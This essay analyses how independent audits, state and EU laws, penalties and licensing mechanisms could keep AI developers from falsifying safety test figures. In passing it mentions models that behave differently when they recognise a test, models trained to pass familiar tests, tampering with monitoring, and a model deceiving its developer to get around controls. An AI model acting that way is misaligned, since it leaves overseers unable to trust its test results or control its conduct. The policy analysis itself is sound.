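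Companies in other industries have often cheated by altering the product rather than the report. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones with software that raises their performance during common speed tests. They also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after an update. HP had programmed the change to take effect months later, which made it harder to detect. An AI developer could similarly try to train a model to behave well only in familiar tests, but Kovařík and colleagues list no case of a developer doing this to a safety test.

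## What audits would AI developers' safety figures need?

The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra mostly tested the model itself. To judge whether a developer's published figures are honest, an auditor would also need the developer's test logs, unreleased models and records of who decided what. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits with this kind of access for every developer of *frontier* AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also gain from more of it.

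Laws in California, New York and Illinois place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). So few developers meet these thresholds that an overseer could audit all of them and wouldn't have to choose what share of reports to sample. Audit intensity then depends on how thorough each audit is, how much the auditor may see and how often the auditor returns.

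### What would the auditors check?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, and unintended behaviour. Auditors would also examine the security of models and data, and harm that can develop through ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In each area, they would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

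The audits would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a wrong impression of the rest. The main product may have strong safeguards while a version built for one customer, or a tool that only staff use, has weak ones. Findings can go out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software links many of its actions together. A thief who copied the model could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

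The proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance, which describe how much others can rely on the auditor's conclusions. The authors consider the cost estimates in the table very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; the developer's written statements; a few interviews | Any intentional concealment |
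| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff across the company | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
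| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the developer's statements without checking them. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, confirms that the tested model is the one customers use, and can detect whether the developer published only favourable results. Selective choices like these are probably the easiest way to influence a figure, so moving from level 1 to level 2 could expose a good deal of exaggeration. Detecting deliberate fraud requires level 3, where the auditor can also account for the developer's computing power and so discover large training runs that the developer didn't disclose.

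Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at level 1. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily, and that level 4 was not yet feasible.

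### What do current rules require?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three laws are very similar. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an audit, which large developers must commission every year from 2028.

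The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with this rule and with its own framework. The auditor may see all material reasonably needed for this, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read it on the premises and can limit the notes they take. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest.

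The prohibition doesn't apply to statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect selective measurement, since a developer can often give a respectable reason for choosing the more convenient test.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when they learn enough to believe that one has occurred. A developer that monitors its systems poorly can therefore report late without breaking the rule. The definition of an incident is also narrow, as most of its categories require death, injury or very large damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

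California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations." Developers do not have to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed in 2025 a register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A New York senator introduced a bill on third-party checks in May 2026, which appears in Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026). DLA Piper describes a draft federal law under which the government would license the auditors that large developers hire.

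The EU AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also apply when a developer gives the European Commission misleading information in response to a request. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for outside evaluators to test the models with the greatest risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

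The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that their companies should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the process. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says that no federal agency supervises any of this. That same month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same.

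| Rule | Who audits | How often | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | – | $1 million |
| California SB 813 | A state-approved auditor, if the developer wants one | Not set | None for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
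| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission or its experts; outside evaluators under the code | When the Commission decides; for the riskiest models under the code | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not set | None |
| Developers' own pledges | Outside evaluators embedded in the company | Ongoing | None |

### Would the penalties deter a false report?

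Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion would gain $750 million by falsely reporting that a new model is below a danger threshold, perhaps because it could then release the model several months earlier. By the earlier rule for all-or-nothing lies, the threat of an audit deters the developer if *a·d·F* is at least $750 million.

The largest EU fine would be $1.8 billion, so the chance of an audit times the chance that it exposes the lie has to be at least 750/1,800, or 42 percent. If the developer knows that an audit is coming, the audit needs at least a 42 percent chance of exposing the lie. But the Commission might impose less than the maximum, and if the developer expected to pay only half, the audit would need at least an 83 percent chance.

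A fine of $1 million can't deter this lie even if detection is certain, because the developer would still keep $749 million. The state would have to prove 750 separate violations to take back the gain. Illinois and New York have a higher limit for repeat violations, but each would still need to prove about 250.

The next table combines the fines with the levels of assurance. The detection probabilities are invented, but they follow Brundage and colleagues' ranking of the levels.

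| Level of audit | Chance of exposing the lie | Expected fine if the maximum is $1.8 billion | Expected fine if the maximum is $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | $90 million | $50,000 |
| 2 | 20% | $360 million | $200,000 |
| 3 | 60% | $1,080 million | $600,000 |

Only a level 3 audit combined with the EU fine would make the lie unprofitable. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs perhaps a few million dollars a year and, under the EU fine, adds $720 million to the expected fine. Under the smaller fine, it adds $400,000, less than the move costs.

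However, a developer caught lying would lose more than the fine. If lost customers and lawsuits cost it another $1 billion, the required chance of detection falls from 42 to 27 percent with the EU fine. With a $1 million fine, the required chance is 75 percent, so deterrence becomes possible, but almost all of it comes from the lost customers and lawsuits.

Customers can react to a lie only if they hear about it. The White House accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Illinois Act doesn't give injured people a new right to sue, so their lawsuits depend on other laws. In California, a court can consider an audit that met the standards identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer that passed such an audit might therefore face less liability for harm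 that the auditor failed to foresee, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Employees can also expose a lie, and they may know about it long before an auditor arrives. If an audit has a 25 percent chance of exposing the lie and an employee independently has the same chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 44 percent. With the EU fine, that is just enough, although neither chance would be enough alone. Employees who might talk also raise the falsification cost *k*, since a manager who wants to change a result has to trust everyone who saw the original.

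In Illinois, developers may not retaliate against employees who manage the risk of serious incidents and report a danger to the authorities. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. DLA Piper notes that New York's Act has no such protections. For audits at level 4, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to people who reveal hidden computing power or stolen models.

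### Who should choose the tests and pay the auditor?

An Illinois auditor checks a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious developer may write one that is easy to follow. In Alonso and Câmara's model, a manager who expects stricter audits similarly chooses an easier test.

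Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Auditors would write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side could adjust them afterwards. They would also keep their test material private and plant recognisable items in it. If a later model reproduced those items, the auditor could tell that the developer had trained it on the test.

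Auditors also need a minimum standard that the developers didn't set alone. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet to agree on standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a testing method. California's agency must consult working groups that include safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies. This at least gives people with no commercial interest in a model a chance to object if a test is too easy.

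Illinois and California both let the developer pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment reduced, partly by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

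The small number of AI developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Professional rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. A firm that divided its work equally among six AI developers would receive about 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that audit firms could also serve other kinds of client. They also want waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

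The overseer can reduce the temptation to lie by making less depend on any one threshold. Suppose the hypothetical developer faces three thresholds, each tied to a separate safeguard, and gains $250 million from a false report on any one of them. If each lie brings its own $1.8 billion fine, a 14 percent chance of detecting each is enough to deter lying, compared with 42 percent for the single threshold. If the developer pays only one fine however many lies the auditor finds, and the chances of finding them are independent, the required chance for each is about 16 percent. Using more thresholds requires more tests, and it works only if a partly restricted release makes sense, but a model that helps people build biological weapons may not have a safe intermediate version.

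### Licences that unsafe developers wouldn't want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* whether a regulator could lead unsafe providers to choose to stay out of the market. In their mechanism, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence limits the provider's earnings according to how its model performs in tests. The regulator sees only the model's behaviour. The mechanism succeeds if non-compliant providers can't expect to recover the fee under any licence, while every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

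In an example with invented numbers, a model is compliant if attacks on it succeed less than 5 percent of the time, and the licence fee is $95 million. One licence pays $100 million if a single test attack fails and nothing if it succeeds. Another pays $265 million, but only if 20 test attacks all fail.

| True rate of successful attacks | Expected earnings with one test attack | Expected earnings with 20 test attacks |
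| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $99 million | $217 million |
| 5% | $95 million | $95 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $32 million |

A provider at 5 percent only recovers its fee, so it has no reason to enter, and a worse one expects a loss. More test attacks separate good and bad providers more clearly, but they require the regulator to allow a larger payout. Singh and colleagues assume a maximum payout, which limits how many test attacks the regulator can use.

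Their main theorem identifies the rules that a mechanism of this kind can enforce. Apart from a technical condition, a rule has to treat any mixture of two non-compliant models as non-compliant. This is because a provider that switches randomly between two models has expected earnings equal to a weighted average of theirs. If neither bad model earns more than the fee under any licence, the mixture can't either. So if a rule counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator can make it profitable only by making at least one of the bad models profitable too.

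A checklist can easily fail this condition. Suppose attacks must succeed less than 5 percent of the time on biology and less than 5 percent on hacking. One model has rates of 0 and 8 percent, and another has 8 and 0, so each fails one test. A provider that sends half its users to each model has a rate of 4 percent on both tests and passes. The regulator could exclude this mixture by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 5 percent, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model has a rate of 4 percent on each.

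Singh and colleagues tried the mechanism on image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. A model that tended to rely on the picture's background couldn't recover its fee of 15, while a model trained to avoid this error reached the maximum payout of 250. The experiment shows that the calculation can work on real data, but it tested bird classification, which is very different from dangerous capabilities.

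The assumptions would be hard to meet with a large AI developer. The developer would have to know how its model performs and care only about expected profit. The tests would have to represent real use, which they don't if the model recognises that it is being tested. The regulator would also need control over the developer's earnings, and few governments could limit what a global company earns from a model. The model's behaviour also can't show whether the company has undisclosed models or protects this one from theft. To check those, auditors would still need the access that Brundage and colleagues describe.

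### Can the audits work in practice?

Developers have good reasons to keep some audit findings secret, because a detailed account of weaknesses would help attackers. Illinois law lets developers decide, within limits, what to redact, and DLA Piper found no provision explicitly entitling the state to see the full report. Without it, the state would have trouble judging the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public receives a summary. Auditors could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but so far only with small systems.

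Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify. The US government has a confidential framework for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates urged the president to publish it. The government could publish the criteria and procedures without revealing any test questions or security details.

A shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many who have it own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclose their shareholdings. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. These compromises seem reasonable while the field is small, although a subcontractor with a large shareholding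 could still influence the most important finding.

An audit fee of $5 million a year would be less than 0.01 percent of the hypothetical developer's turnover, but delay could cost much more. If a new model would add 5 percent to a turnover of $60 billion, each week of waiting would cost about $58 million in sales. Developers will therefore press for short audits, and they may have some success. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the June order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Thirty days might be enough for a level 1 audit, but a level 2 audit takes months.

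A yearly audit also misses a lot when releases are frequent. A developer that released a model every two months would release about five between audits. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency to what the auditor is checking. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine new models and incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor changes in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the developer made a material change. There is no agreed definition of "material" yet, and a developer could exploit a loose one by describing a new model as a small update.

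Even a competent audit can give false assurance. A level 1 auditor who reports no evidence of danger may have had three weeks and no access to internal records, but the developer's customers may remember only that the model passed. Stating the audit's level and exclusions on the first page of the report would help. A body that inspects the auditors would also help, like the one the United States created for financial auditing after Enron collapsed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked in November 2026 who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. California plans procedures for suspending approved auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest, but the procedures won't cover auditors who never seek the state's approval.

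### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

Medicare can compare some 3,000 hospitals and look for unusual patterns in their reports, but an overseer of six AI developers has too few companies to estimate a normal rate of failure. Auditing a random sample of one or two would leave most of the industry unaudited. The overseer also can't easily assign audits to some developers and not others to test whether audits work.

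Medicare also sets the prices that hospitals receive, so it can reduce the reward for an indicator that is easy to falsify. The reward for a good AI safety figure comes from customers, investors and the value of an earlier release, and no overseer sets it. A regulator can decide which thresholds trigger which restrictions, but it doesn't control most of the indicator weight *b*, so it has to rely more on audits and penalties than a health insurer does.

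An AI auditor can repeat the developer's tests, which a hospital's auditor can't do. But an AI model, unlike a bloodstream infection, may behave differently when it is being tested, and repeating the test accurately would then reproduce the same misleading result. Auditors therefore also need to see how the model behaves in real use, with protections for users' privacy.

The largest difference is in the harm. When a hospital hides infections, records may eventually show how many patients it injured, and the hospital can usually pay the fine. The state laws on AI cover events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. There may be no earlier events to learn from, and a developer that caused a much larger disaster might not survive to pay for it. Medicare can check a hospital's data months after submission and recover money later. For the most dangerous AI capabilities,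 the auditor has to finish before the developer releases the model or, in some cases, before the developer's own staff start using it.
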